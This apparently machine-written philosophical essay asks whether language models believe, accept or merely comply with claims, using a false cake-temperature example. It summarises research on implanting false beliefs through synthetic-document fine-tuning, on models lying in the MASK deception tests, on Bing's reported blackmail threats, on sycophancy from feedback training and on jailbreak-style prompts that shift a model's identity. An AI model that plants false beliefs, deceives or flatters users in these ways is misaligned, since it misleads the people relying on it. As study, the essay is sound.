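# Whether a language model can accept or resist information, and how its belief updating compares with a person's

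## What belief, acceptance and updating mean, and where a language model can change

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text and writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. New information usually changes its answers. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how to interpret that change. The model may have come to believe the new claim, may be reasoning from it temporarily without believing it, or may just be producing the words its user asked for. People also repeat things they doubt and argue from premises they reject, but everyone has long practice at telling these cases apart in other people.

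### One false claim, told three ways

Suppose a person hears from a friend that cakes bake at 450 °F (about 230 °C) instead of the usual 350 °F (about 175 °C). A language model reads the same claim in its prompt, the text that a user or a company supplies before the model answers. A second copy of the model is trained on thousands of documents that present 450 °F as ordinary kitchen knowledge. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested both prompting and training with this and other false claims, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model from Meta.

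All three may answer "450" to the direct question, so that question does little to tell them apart. Slocum and colleagues therefore also used indirect tasks. They asked for the control code for a smart oven, the safety rules of a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run because heat affects how fast they wear out. A person who really believed the friend would show it in similar ways, first in how they set the oven.

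### Belief and credence

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives everyday examples, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can believe this without thinking about the mug at that moment or having weighed the matter first.

A belief is easier to describe by its effects than to define. Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* lists six tendencies of a believer. Someone who believes the friend about cakes will tend to say yes if asked whether they bake at 450 °F, feel that it is so when she considers the question, and believe what she takes to follow from it. She will also tend to use it as a premise, be surprised when a recipe gives 350 °F, and set the oven to 450 °F when she wants to bake a cake. Other states of mind can block any of these tendencies while the belief remains.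 The Encyclopedia's example is a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it. People can also show the outward signs of a belief without having it.

Loosely defined, a belief is a state of taking a claim to be true that shapes what its holder says, infers and does. Most sides of the dispute could accept this definition, but they disagree about what such a state consists of.

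Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, where 0 means certainty that the claim is false and 1 means certainty that it is true. Bets give one way to measure it. Someone who thinks a restaurant three times likelier to be open than closed should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open, so her credence is 0.75. (Credence and belief may still come apart. The holder of one ticket in a huge fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and yet, on some accounts, not believe it, because she regards the question as open.)

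Paying for forecasts is another method. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a scheme based on the Brier score, in which a person announces a credence x and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim proves true and 1 − x² dollars if it proves false. If her real credence is c, her expected payment works out as

1 − c + c² − (x − c)²

which is largest when x equals c. Exaggeration and false modesty both cost her money. Neither method carries over to a language model, which cannot collect a payment and may not care about one. A model that prints "I am 70% confident" has produced one more piece of text, and researchers have to check it against the rest of what the model does.

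### Acceptance and compliance

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined accepting a claim p as having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". The person who accepts p uses it as a premise in some setting, whether or not it seems true to her. For example, a lawyer who thinks her client is guilty can still base the defence on his innocence, looking for another culprit and for an innocent reason why he was at the scene. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, credits a case of this kind to Cohen.

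Bratman (1992) argued in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and that such acceptance differs from supposing or pretending. In a case of his that Engel retells, a woman planning to build a house collects estimates from plumbers and carpenters. Because she is unsure she can afford the house, she takes the highest estimates as given when deciding whether to start. She would reason differently if she were offered a bet on the actual cost. A person can also believe a claim without accepting it. A man may believe that a ladder is stable but not take this as given until he has checked it, because the stakes are high.

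Engel drew six contrasts between belief and acceptance. People cannot believe something at will, but they can decide to accept it. Belief aims at truth, follows evidence and ought to fit with the believer's other beliefs. Acceptance aims at success and can go against the evidence, and although the things a person accepts should be consistent with each other, they may conflict with what she believes. Belief comes in degrees, while acceptance is all or nothing. Belief also does not vary with the setting, but acceptance can. In Soter's example from *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, a lawyer may accept her client's innocence in the courtroom but not at brunch with her friends.

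Some of this is hard to apply to a language model, because there is no agreed account of what it would mean for a model to decide to accept something. The idea that acceptance can change with the setting looks more promising, since a model that answers 450 °F under one prompt and 350 °F under the next resembles the lawyer leaving court. But a model loses whatever it took from a prompt once the prompt is gone, so the pattern fits a short-lived belief as well as it fits acceptance.

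Feeling doesn't help us tell whether a model believes a claim either. Cohen defined belief as the disposition to feel a claim true. On his definition, whether a model believes anything would depend on whether it feels anything, which nobody knows how to test. Alston thought this definition too narrow, and counted the tendencies to infer and to act as part of belief as well. But he observed that a person who accepts a claim has nearly all the tendencies of someone who believes it, and chiefly lacks the tendency to feel that it is true.

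Soter's account of acceptance suggests a more usable test. On her view, a person who accepts something keeps her original belief but prevents it from having its normal effects on her reasoning and action. If a model that has read about 450 °F still represents 350 °F internally, and would return to it once the prompt stopped influencing its answers, then acceptance describes the model's state better than belief does.

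Compliance requires less than belief or acceptance. It means saying or doing what someone asked, whatever one believes or accepts. A shop assistant whose manager tells him to quote 450 °F to customers complies by quoting it, even if he draws no conclusions from it. The lawyer, unlike him, does draw conclusions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) also treats belief and compliance as separate things to measure. One test is whether a single hidden quantity, interpreted as a degree of belief, predicts how a model will respond to new prompts. A separate question is how far the model follows the decision rules or payoffs in its instructions. Cohen asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members believe or what they accept, but a model's answer may express neither.

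### From a prompt to an answer

A model's input, called its context, is a single string of text containing the instructions, the conversation so far and the latest question. The program cuts this string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings pass through many layers in sequence. In each layer, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain, an operation called attention first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then reworks the numbers for each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers for the last token to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

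After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. After "Bake the cake at", it should favour "350". The program picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds, each with everything the model has written so far as part of its context.

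If the sentence "Cakes bake at 450 °F" appears near the start of the context, attention can carry that information forward to where the model predicts a temperature, making 450 more likely and 350 less likely. Researchers call this kind of change in behaviour, which comes from the text alone, in-context learning.

A single answer is weak evidence of what a model believes, because the choice among likely tokens is usually partly random. The same model can answer 450 in one run and 350 in the next. The probability of the token "450" is also not the same as a credence that cakes bake at 450 °F. In a story about a careless baker who ruins a cake, 450 may be the most likely next word because it is the wrong temperature.

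*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that training rewards token prediction from start to finish, so if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens rather than about things like ovens. Herrmann and Levinstein think that arguments of this type confuse what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and people track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. A model trained to predict text about ovens might track some truths about ovens for the same reason. Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that such tracking is possible.

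### Context and weights

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computation. In the main phase, pre-training, the program predicts the next token in a passage from the ones before it, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

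A language model can hold new information about cakes in its context or its weights. A claim that arrives in a prompt enters the context and leaves the weights unchanged, so a new conversation starts without it. Some chat products save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next, but the model then reads the claim again as text, much as it did the first time.

People have no such clear division. The Encyclopedia gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, thinks no more about it, and several days later tells his daughter during an internet video about molluscs. Reading the fact once made a lasting change in him. A model that read the same sentence in a prompt could not recall the fact in a later conversation unless it had already learned it in training or someone supplied the sentence again.

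The second place a language model can change is its weights. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, and Slocum and colleagues used a version called synthetic document fine-tuning. For each false claim, they had a language model write academic papers, news articles, textbooks and other documents as if from a world where the claim was true. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. After that, no prompt has to mention 450 °F, because the model uses the altered weights in every conversation.

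A lasting change to a model can still be shallow. Someone could train a model to print "450" in reply to one question without changing anything else it produces about baking. That change would last as long as the weights did, but it would only be a trained recitation. Experiments are needed to show whether Slocum and colleagues' method does better, and their fine-tuned Llama did hold on to most of its false claims more firmly under challenge than the prompted one.

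Pre-training produces a model that continues text. A second phase teaches it to converse and to do what users ask. Herrmann and Levinstein describe one method for this, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Usually a second model learns to predict people's ratings and does some of the rating. This training makes models more conversational and better at what Herrmann and Levinstein call "telling users what they want to hear".

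The phase of training that makes a model useful also makes it compliant, which makes its beliefs harder to study. A user who says that cakes bake at 450 °F probably wants an answer that goes along with the claim, and the model has been trained extensively to give such answers. If the user then asks directly about oven temperature, a compliant answer looks the same as a sincere one.

### How far a claim should move a credence

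Updating is a change in belief or credence in response to new input. Credences have a standard rule for it, Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the claim, E for the new evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

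A claim's odds after the evidence equal its odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Someone who rarely bakes might give the 450 °F claim a credence of 0.1, or odds of 1:9. Her friend is four times as likely to tell her this if it is true as if it is false, so hearing it raises her odds to 4:9 and her credence to 4 / (4 + 9), or about 0.31. Her credence has tripled, but she should still think the claim is probably false. A professional baker who starts at 0.001 and hears the same thing from the same friend goes from odds of 1:999 to 4:999, a credence of about 0.004. He will still say 350 °F and may seem stubborn, but he gave the friend's word exactly as much weight as she did, since both multiplied their odds by four.

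So resistance, meaning keeping a prior answer despite a contrary claim, can be the right response to the evidence. The same arithmetic distinguishes persuasion, which changes a belief through reasons or evidence, from pressure, which pushes towards a conclusion without adding any relevant fact. If the friend repeats the claim more loudly, and would have done so whether or not it was true, the multiplier is 1 and the odds should stay the same.

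Bayes' rule governs how to revise credences, or degrees of belief. A separate family of logical rules covers which outright beliefs to give up when a new one conflicts with them. Both apply only to something that has credences or beliefs to revise.

### Where the views part

Whether the cake claim has changed what a model believes depends on three questions, and the main views answer them differently.

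Philosophers disagree about what kind of state counts as a belief. On a representational view, the believer must contain something that stands for the claim and plays the right role in reasoning. Herrmann and Levinstein look for such a state in language models, partly because researchers can inspect a network's insides completely, while in 2024 they thought its behaviour offered little evidence. The point about behaviour is weaker now that models write code and carry out tasks with tools. Other philosophers care mainly about the pattern of behaviour. The Encyclopedia describes an alien called Rudolfo who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about filing deadlines, although nobody knows what is in his head. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) cites Daniel Dennett's argument for an even lower standard, on which a thermostat has beliefs if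 a belief is merely an informational state. The choice of view affects whether a researcher who wants to know if a model believes the 450 °F figure should study its internal activations or read the code it wrote for the oven.

When a user makes a claim about cakes in a prompt, there are three candidates for what might come to believe it. The first is an entity that exists only in that conversation. Chalmers argued in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people who talk to a model are dealing with a "quasi-agent" that has quasi-beliefs. This is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, distinct from the abstract model and from the hardware. If he is right, this candidate lasts no longer than the conversation. The second is the trained network, which can serve many conversations at once and whose weights the prompt has not changed. The third is a character the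 model plays, who could hold many different beliefs about cakes.

Standards differ for how lasting and how well-founded a change must be to count as an update. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) requires very little duration, treating shifts in a model's internal representations while it writes a single answer as belief formation. Slocum and colleagues require much more. The claim must spread to related tasks, withstand argument, and be represented inside the model like something it learned in ordinary training. Some philosophers cited in the Encyclopedia hold that only something able to update its beliefs rationally can have beliefs. On their view, if a model could do no better than switch to 450 °F for anyone who insisted, and back to 350 °F for the next person who did, it would have no belief about cakes to change.

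## The view that a model plays a believer and does not become one

On the role-play view, a language model in conversation is like a novelist writing a character. A novelist can write a scene in which a friend persuades a stubborn baker to change his mind about oven temperatures, without the novelist's own view changing. Similarly, a speaker in a conversation with a model may first insist on 350 °F and later accept 450 °F, but nothing outside the text has accepted or resisted the claim.

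### How a prompt casts a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this view in detail. It deals mainly with base models, which have only been pre-trained. To turn a base model into a chatbot, a developer places some text before the user's first message. This text introduces a dialogue, describes one of the speakers (as a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, for example) and gives a few sample exchanges. The model then continues the text in a way that fits its training data, and the most likely continuation is what a person fitting that description would say next.

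The conversation keeps adding to the description of the character the model is playing, so a user can change that character without meaning to. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on a version of GPT-4, reportedly declared its love for a user and threatened blackmail. Shanahan and colleagues point out that novels and films are full of rejected lovers and rogue machines, and that a model given the right cues will continue those stories.

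The same account covers the cake claim. A user who insists on 450 °F is adding lines to a script. In some scripts a polite assistant gives way to a confident customer, and in others an expert stands firm. Whether the model yields or resists, it is continuing one of these scripts without judging whether the claim is true.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model is role-playing even when it makes a mistake that looks sincere. They imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which therefore names France as champions. A person who did this would have a false belief, but on their view the model is playing a well-informed, truthful person speaking in 2018. They call the model together with the program that samples its words a simulator, and the characters it produces simulacra. They hold that a character can appear to have beliefs, but the simulator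 has none. They write that "it is role-play all the way down", meaning that there is no true self behind the characters for a user to uncover.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues think a model is closer to an improviser who has not settled on a character than to an actor playing Hamlet, who has read the play and knows who he is. They use the game of twenty questions to show why.

A user asks the model to think of an object without naming it. A person would pick something, say a teaspoon, and answer each question about that. The model says it is ready, but no object appears in the text. It may answer no when asked whether the thing is alive, which rules out cats and oak trees, and yes when asked whether it fits in a pocket, which rules out pianos. Each answer only has to fit the ones before it. When the user gives up and asks what the object was, many objects still fit, and the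 model names one of them.

The user can then ask the program to regenerate that last reply. The program keeps the earlier questions and answers and draws again from the model's probabilities. The first reply may have named a teaspoon and the second a key. If the model had settled on a teaspoon at the start, both replies should have named it. Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible objects as being in "superposition", meaning a probability distribution over everything still consistent with the text. They think a model's character works the same way. At any moment many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

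For anyone studying persuasion this is awkward. Suppose a user argues for 450 °F, and out of 100 regenerated replies 30 concede and 70 stand by 350 °F. A researcher who saved one of the 30 would report that the argument had worked, and a researcher who saved one of the 70 would report resistance. Neither would have described the model properly. (Tests that branch one conversation into several start from this problem.)

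But the game is a special case. It depends on a fact that exists only if the player makes it up and remembers it, and the model in the example has nowhere to store it. Shanahan and colleagues say in a footnote that this is easy to fix, since the model could record an object in a note hidden from the user. Models that write out their reasoning before replying can do that, as long as the note stays in the context. What a model has learned about ovens or capital cities doesn't depend on a choice made during the conversation, so regenerating the answer to "What is the capital of France?" should keep giving Paris.

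Shanahan and colleagues use this difference themselves. They say that when a model is making things up, its regenerated answers vary widely in meaning. When it repeats a falsehood "in good faith", because its weights hold wrong information, the answers hardly vary. A model playing a liar may also answer consistently within one conversation, but its story should change with the listener. In their example, a dishonest car dealer should lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. So they can tell guessing, error and lying apart by behaviour, much as one might with people, but they decline to call the steady state a belief.

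### A claim about a word

In an earlier paper, Shanahan wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything" because all it does is predict sequences, and some philosophers took him to mean that such systems cannot have beliefs. He rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). When he writes that models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" does not always fit what a model says, even where it would fit if a person said the same thing.

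Shanahan ranks systems by how well the word "belief" suits them. The bare model, a function that takes in tokens and returns probabilities, ranks lowest. It does nothing until someone builds a program around it, and he finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. A chatbot ranks higher because it at least behaves, and he doesn't object to people saying loosely that ChatGPT "thinks" someone wrote a certain paper. But a simple chatbot can't go over to a pot and see whether it is full of water, and Shanahan thinks "belief" belongs where someone looks, finds something out and acts differently afterwards. Systems that take in images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot come closer to this by degrees. Many current systems do the first three, so by his ranking they call for less caution about the word than the chatbot in his example.

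Role play remains relevant as systems improve. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan considered future robots that could act convincingly like people, and thought that how to describe them would be an especially delicate question if they played a whole distribution of characters at once.

### When a description becomes an instruction

Some of the best evidence for the role-play view comes from researchers who are willing to attribute beliefs to models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, count a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing it predicts what the system does. They wanted clear cases of models lying, so they needed to know what a model believed while it said something else. They found this harder than with people or animals, because a model's beliefs depend far more on context, and because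 a description of a situation readily prompts a model to play a part in it.

One of their examples comes from MASK, a set of prompts for measuring dishonesty. In the prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been an incident there, and the President has come to inspect and asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, answered that the facility was completely secure, which counts as a lie under MASK's scoring rules. But it also wrote that it snapped to attention and that its face was a mask of calm. A person trying to deceive a president wouldn't narrate their own posture, and Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was treating the prompt as an exercise in fiction.

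Smith and colleagues tested the suspicion by asking several Google models whether such prompts were likely to turn up in real use. All except Gemma 3 27B rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than real developers' prompts. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's author. It very often named an AI safety researcher or an engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. They admit that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model may not consider whether a scene is real unless asked.

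If a model can treat "you are an agent" as a description of a role to play, it can treat "cakes bake at 450 °F" as part of a fiction too. An experimenter who puts the second sentence in a prompt means it as evidence or testimony, but the model may continue the text as if it had been asked for a story in which the sentence is true. It would answer "450" whether it had accepted the claim or was only continuing the story.

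### What could hold the belief

Suppose the role-play view is wrong and something does hold a belief about cakes. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) survey what that something could be. They draw heavily on Chalmers, who attributes a model's quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to one conversation. By their account, he reached this view by setting conditions for whatever a user talks to. It must process the user's words, produce the replies, last through the conversation and be a single system. Its apparent beliefs and desires must also fit together and be the ones a theorist would attribute to it.

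The trained model, defined by its structure and weights, meets these conditions poorly. Chalmers objects that it is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, that it stays the same throughout a conversation, and that its behaviour varies too wildly between contexts for any one description to fit. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a different premise, that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Goldstein and Lederman therefore look for an entity whose behaviour a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs would predict, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. A model that defends 350 °F to one user and 450 °F to another is hard to predict in this way.

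A particular piece of hardware is no better a candidate. The program may compute one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may work on many people's conversations at once.

Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest of the established candidates is the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of hardware. Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, because some products switch between models partway through a conversation. Suppose a user persuades a standard model to accept 450 °F, and the product then sends the next question to a slower reasoning model, which reads the exchange so far and answers. If a thread held the belief, the believer is still there after the switch, but if a virtual instance held it, that believer is gone and a new one is working from the transcript.

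The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. On a common view, someone remains the same person from one moment to the next because her memories, beliefs and character carry over. Birch argues that only the transcript and a similarity of weights connect one step of a model's computation to the next, and that this is too little, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) describe this as illusionism about characters, the view that the user projects a mind onto the text.

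Beckmann and Butlin reply that each step uses the results of earlier computation as well as the earlier words, because the model's attention layers store vectors for each token that later tokens can use. In Llama 3 70B, the step at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. A defender of Birch could reply that the stored vectors add no information to the transcript and the weights, since the program can delete them all and recompute them from those two. Whether this matters depends on whether continuity of mind requires information that exists nowhere else, or only the right kind of causal link from one step to the next.

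The character a model plays is also a candidate for the thing that has beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin introduce two versions of this idea, one tying a persona to a single conversation and the other tying it to the model. They cite experiments in which fine-tuning a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code gave it a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated settings, and other work that found directions in a model's activations corresponding to character traits. Shanahan and colleagues took no position on whether models represent their characters internally, but they wrote that further training after the base model might blur the line between simulator and character. The experiments Beckmann and Butlin cite suggest that it does. A persona that training can shift and that recurs across conversations is more stable than a part improvised for one user, though it could still lack beliefs.

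### What "it changed its mind" would mean

Suppose a user argues for 450 °F until the model agrees. If the weights hold the model's beliefs, those beliefs have not changed, because the weights are the same as before. Only training could change them, as when Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on their false documents. A researcher could then learn about the model's settled belief from a resistant answer in a chat only if the wording of the chat had not hidden that belief.

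If the conversation holds the belief, that belief changed between the first answer and the last, and the change ended with the chat. If another user gets 350 °F a minute later, the model hasn't contradicted itself, because she is talking to a different believer. Oddly, on this view fine-tuning persuades nobody, because no conversation continues through the training. Each new conversation starts out believing 450 °F, as a child might who grew up in a house where everyone baked at that temperature.

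If the character holds the belief, a researcher has to decide whether one character changed its mind or another took over. A user might give the assistant a reason, such as a test report on a new kind of oven. If the assistant concedes the point and otherwise stays the same, that resembles persuasion. If the user instead writes "you are an apprentice whose master always baked at 450 °F", the answer changes just as much, but the assistant hasn't been persuaded, because the apprentice is now speaking.

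On the strict role-play view none of these descriptions is literally true. The user added text and the probabilities of the next words moved.

### Parts that can be dropped

A person who plays a part still has beliefs of their own. A lawyer arguing that her client is innocent has her own opinion of him, and that is why we call her courtroom manner a performance. Shanahan and colleagues say that a model has no such beliefs behind the characters it plays. If so, the comparison with acting is much weaker, because it is hard to tell a performance that never stops and has no performer from simply being that way.

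After the MASK prompts, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. It almost always dropped the secret agent role and identified itself as Gemini again. They also told Gemini in its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) that it was Qwen, a rival model. This identity was very hard to dislodge. Ordinary questioning failed, but strong evidence that the model could not be Qwen sometimes worked, as did prompts like those people use to break a model's safety training.

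Both prompts assign a role, so a strict role-play view treats them alike. But they differed in the way that pretence differs from belief in people. An actor can stop pretending when the director asks, but someone who has misremembered her blood type can't drop the mistake on request, though a laboratory report might correct it. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, and they suggest that it did so because it was more plausible. All four models they asked rated the Qwen prompts far more believable than the MASK ones.

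The obvious rival explanation is that Gemini is obeying its system prompt, which developers train it to follow over many turns. Smith and colleagues also tried the wording "Pretend you are Qwen" and far-fetched characters, and Gemini kept to neither as firmly. They take this as evidence against mere obedience. It is some evidence, but an obedient model might well treat "pretend", unlike "you are", as permission to stop.

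If a model played a part that no request could end, that spread into its inferences and code, and that changed only in response to evidence, the model would have nearly all the tendencies that Alston listed for belief, except perhaps the feeling that the claim is true. Calling this role play would then require a further reason. Shanahan's reason is that models lack contact with the world, but this weakens as they get tools. If a model's code sets a bakery's ovens to 450 °F, the cakes will burn whether or not the model was playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues conceded something similar in 2023, when they wrote that the distinction between acting for oneself and playing someone who does "starts to look a little moot" once a model can send email.

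### Assertion without belief

Saying something sincerely normally implies believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true but is absurd to assert. The speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining, then denies believing it. If she is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the absurdity disappears, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to believing it. On the role-play view, all of a model's statements are a little like reading aloud, so it is useful to know whether models can distinguish reading aloud from sincere assertion.

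In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They picked 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates that a language model had generated, and put each into a Moore sentence, an ordinary sentence and a flat contradiction. Each model read that a woman named Robin sincerely says one of these sentences, and judged whether it makes sense. Overall, the models ranked Moore sentences between the other two kinds, as people do.

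The models accepted Moore's sentence far more often when, in the story, Robin read the claim from a worksheet and added her own comment. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't, compared with only 6 and 15 points for the ordinary sentence. So most of the models were responding to what Robin was doing with the words, not just to their form.

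Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the models reached their answers by thinking about Robin's state of mind. They asked each model what Robin would be likely to say in twelve situations, and separately which situations she might be in if she uttered Moore's sentence. The two sets of answers often did not match. In one situation Robin has good evidence for a claim but cannot bring herself to believe it, like someone on a glass walkway who has read the safety inspection and still expects to fall. When asked what she would say there, most of the models ruled out Moore's sentence and expected her to deny the claim. But when they were given the sentence and asked about her situation, they treated this one as a possible explanation. Reasoning made mismatches of this type more common in every model family. The Qwen models and Haiku also named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning.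 Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and do not derive it from what a speaker must do to assert something.

This is roughly what one would expect on the role-play view, since a system can learn from text how sincere speakers talk without being one. But the evidence is indirect, because the models were judging Robin and never made assertions of their own. A philosophy student would also think of Moore on seeing the sentence, and nobody would infer from this that she has no beliefs. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its judgement. Larger commercial models might also do better. A more direct experiment would be to have a model tell a user that cakes bake at 350 °F, ask the model whether it believes that, and then check the temperature in the code it writes for the oven.

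## The view that a belief is whatever best predicts behaviour

Researchers can check what a model says against what else it does, for example by reading the oven code it writes. Interpretationists think such behaviour settles what the model believes. If its answers, code and cost estimates are what one would expect from a rational agent that believes cakes bake at 350 °F, then on this view the model believes it too. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that the view does not require consciousness or a particular inner counterpart to each belief. It also implies that the model would still have the belief if someone called its behaviour a performance.

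### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), compared three ways of predicting what something will do. The first uses physics, as a cook does, roughly, when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The second relies on the thing's design. Someone can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expects it to do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

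In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. A listener who hears her side of the call gathers that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and that she wants him to buy wine. The listener can predict that a car will pull up and two people will get out, one holding a bottle. A Martian who could only track particles might predict the same thing, but would have to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way.

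Dennett held that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that its beliefs are those the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. Goldstein and Lederman turned this into a formula, which Smolin and Wilder quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. A system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well", a threshold the formula leaves unspecified.

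This view can seem to make belief depend on the observer, and Dennett's early version came close to that. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. By 1981 he was discouraging that reading. He argued that people can choose whether to take up the intentional stance, but whether it would work is a fact about the system. A Martian who followed every particle of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares would not need the word "belief", but would miss that the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements of his fingers and voice, and that the market would have responded in the same way.

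Engineers studying a language model are in nearly the same position as the Martian. They can compute every number in the model, but the arithmetic alone would not show them that it will answer a question about cakes, write oven code and draw up a bakery's budget as if 350 °F were the right baking temperature.

On this view, we attribute beliefs and desires together. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a system's desires as the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs as the views that would have to be true for those actions to promote them. A man who sets his oven to 450 °F may want a good cake and believe that cakes bake at that temperature, or he may want to ruin the party and believe that they bake at 350 °F. We would need to see more of his behaviour to tell which.

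Goldstein and Levinstein address the worry that a system that only produces text may do too little for this view to apply to it. They reply that people now do much of their work in text, and they point to coding agents, which are language models that plan a task, edit files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a test is failing and wants to fix it. But they see two complications: a user's prompt sets the agent's goals, and each session starts afresh.

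### Updating as a change of interpretation

If a belief is whatever best predicts behaviour, then an update is a change in what best predicts it. Under Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs, a predictor can track these changes by crediting the system with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special account of how it arose. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because she correctly believes that Jones told her so, that he is fairly clever and that he did not mean to deceive her. The woman whose friend recommends 450 °F fits this pattern. If the friend convinces her, a predictor who still thinks she believes 350 °F is correct will be wrong about how she sets her oven.

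Suppose a model reads the same claim in its prompt. If its answers, code and cost estimates then all fit 450 °F, the best interpretation of the model has changed, so its belief has too. If it tells the user 450 but writes 350 into the code, a better hypothesis is that it still believes the figure is 350 °F and wants to agree with the user, which is compliance. The model resists the claim if its old belief still best predicts its behaviour after it reads the claim.

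*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a stricter approach that requires the interpretation to stay consistent over time. If an observer can treat a system as having certain credences now, she should be able to treat it as having the credences that Bayes' rule gives after its next input.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that someone has a belief only if they can change it in response to strong contrary evidence. One might conclude that a trained model has no beliefs, because its weights no longer change. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do adapt to what they read in their context, and that losing the new belief afterwards doesn't count against them, because people forget things too. An interpretationist can easily accept this answer, because on her view a change of belief requires only a change in behaviour.

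### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder based an experiment on this view. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case depended on one unknown fact. In the first domain, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them, and the unknown was whether a named player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social-science experiment, and the unknown was whether the average outcome would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

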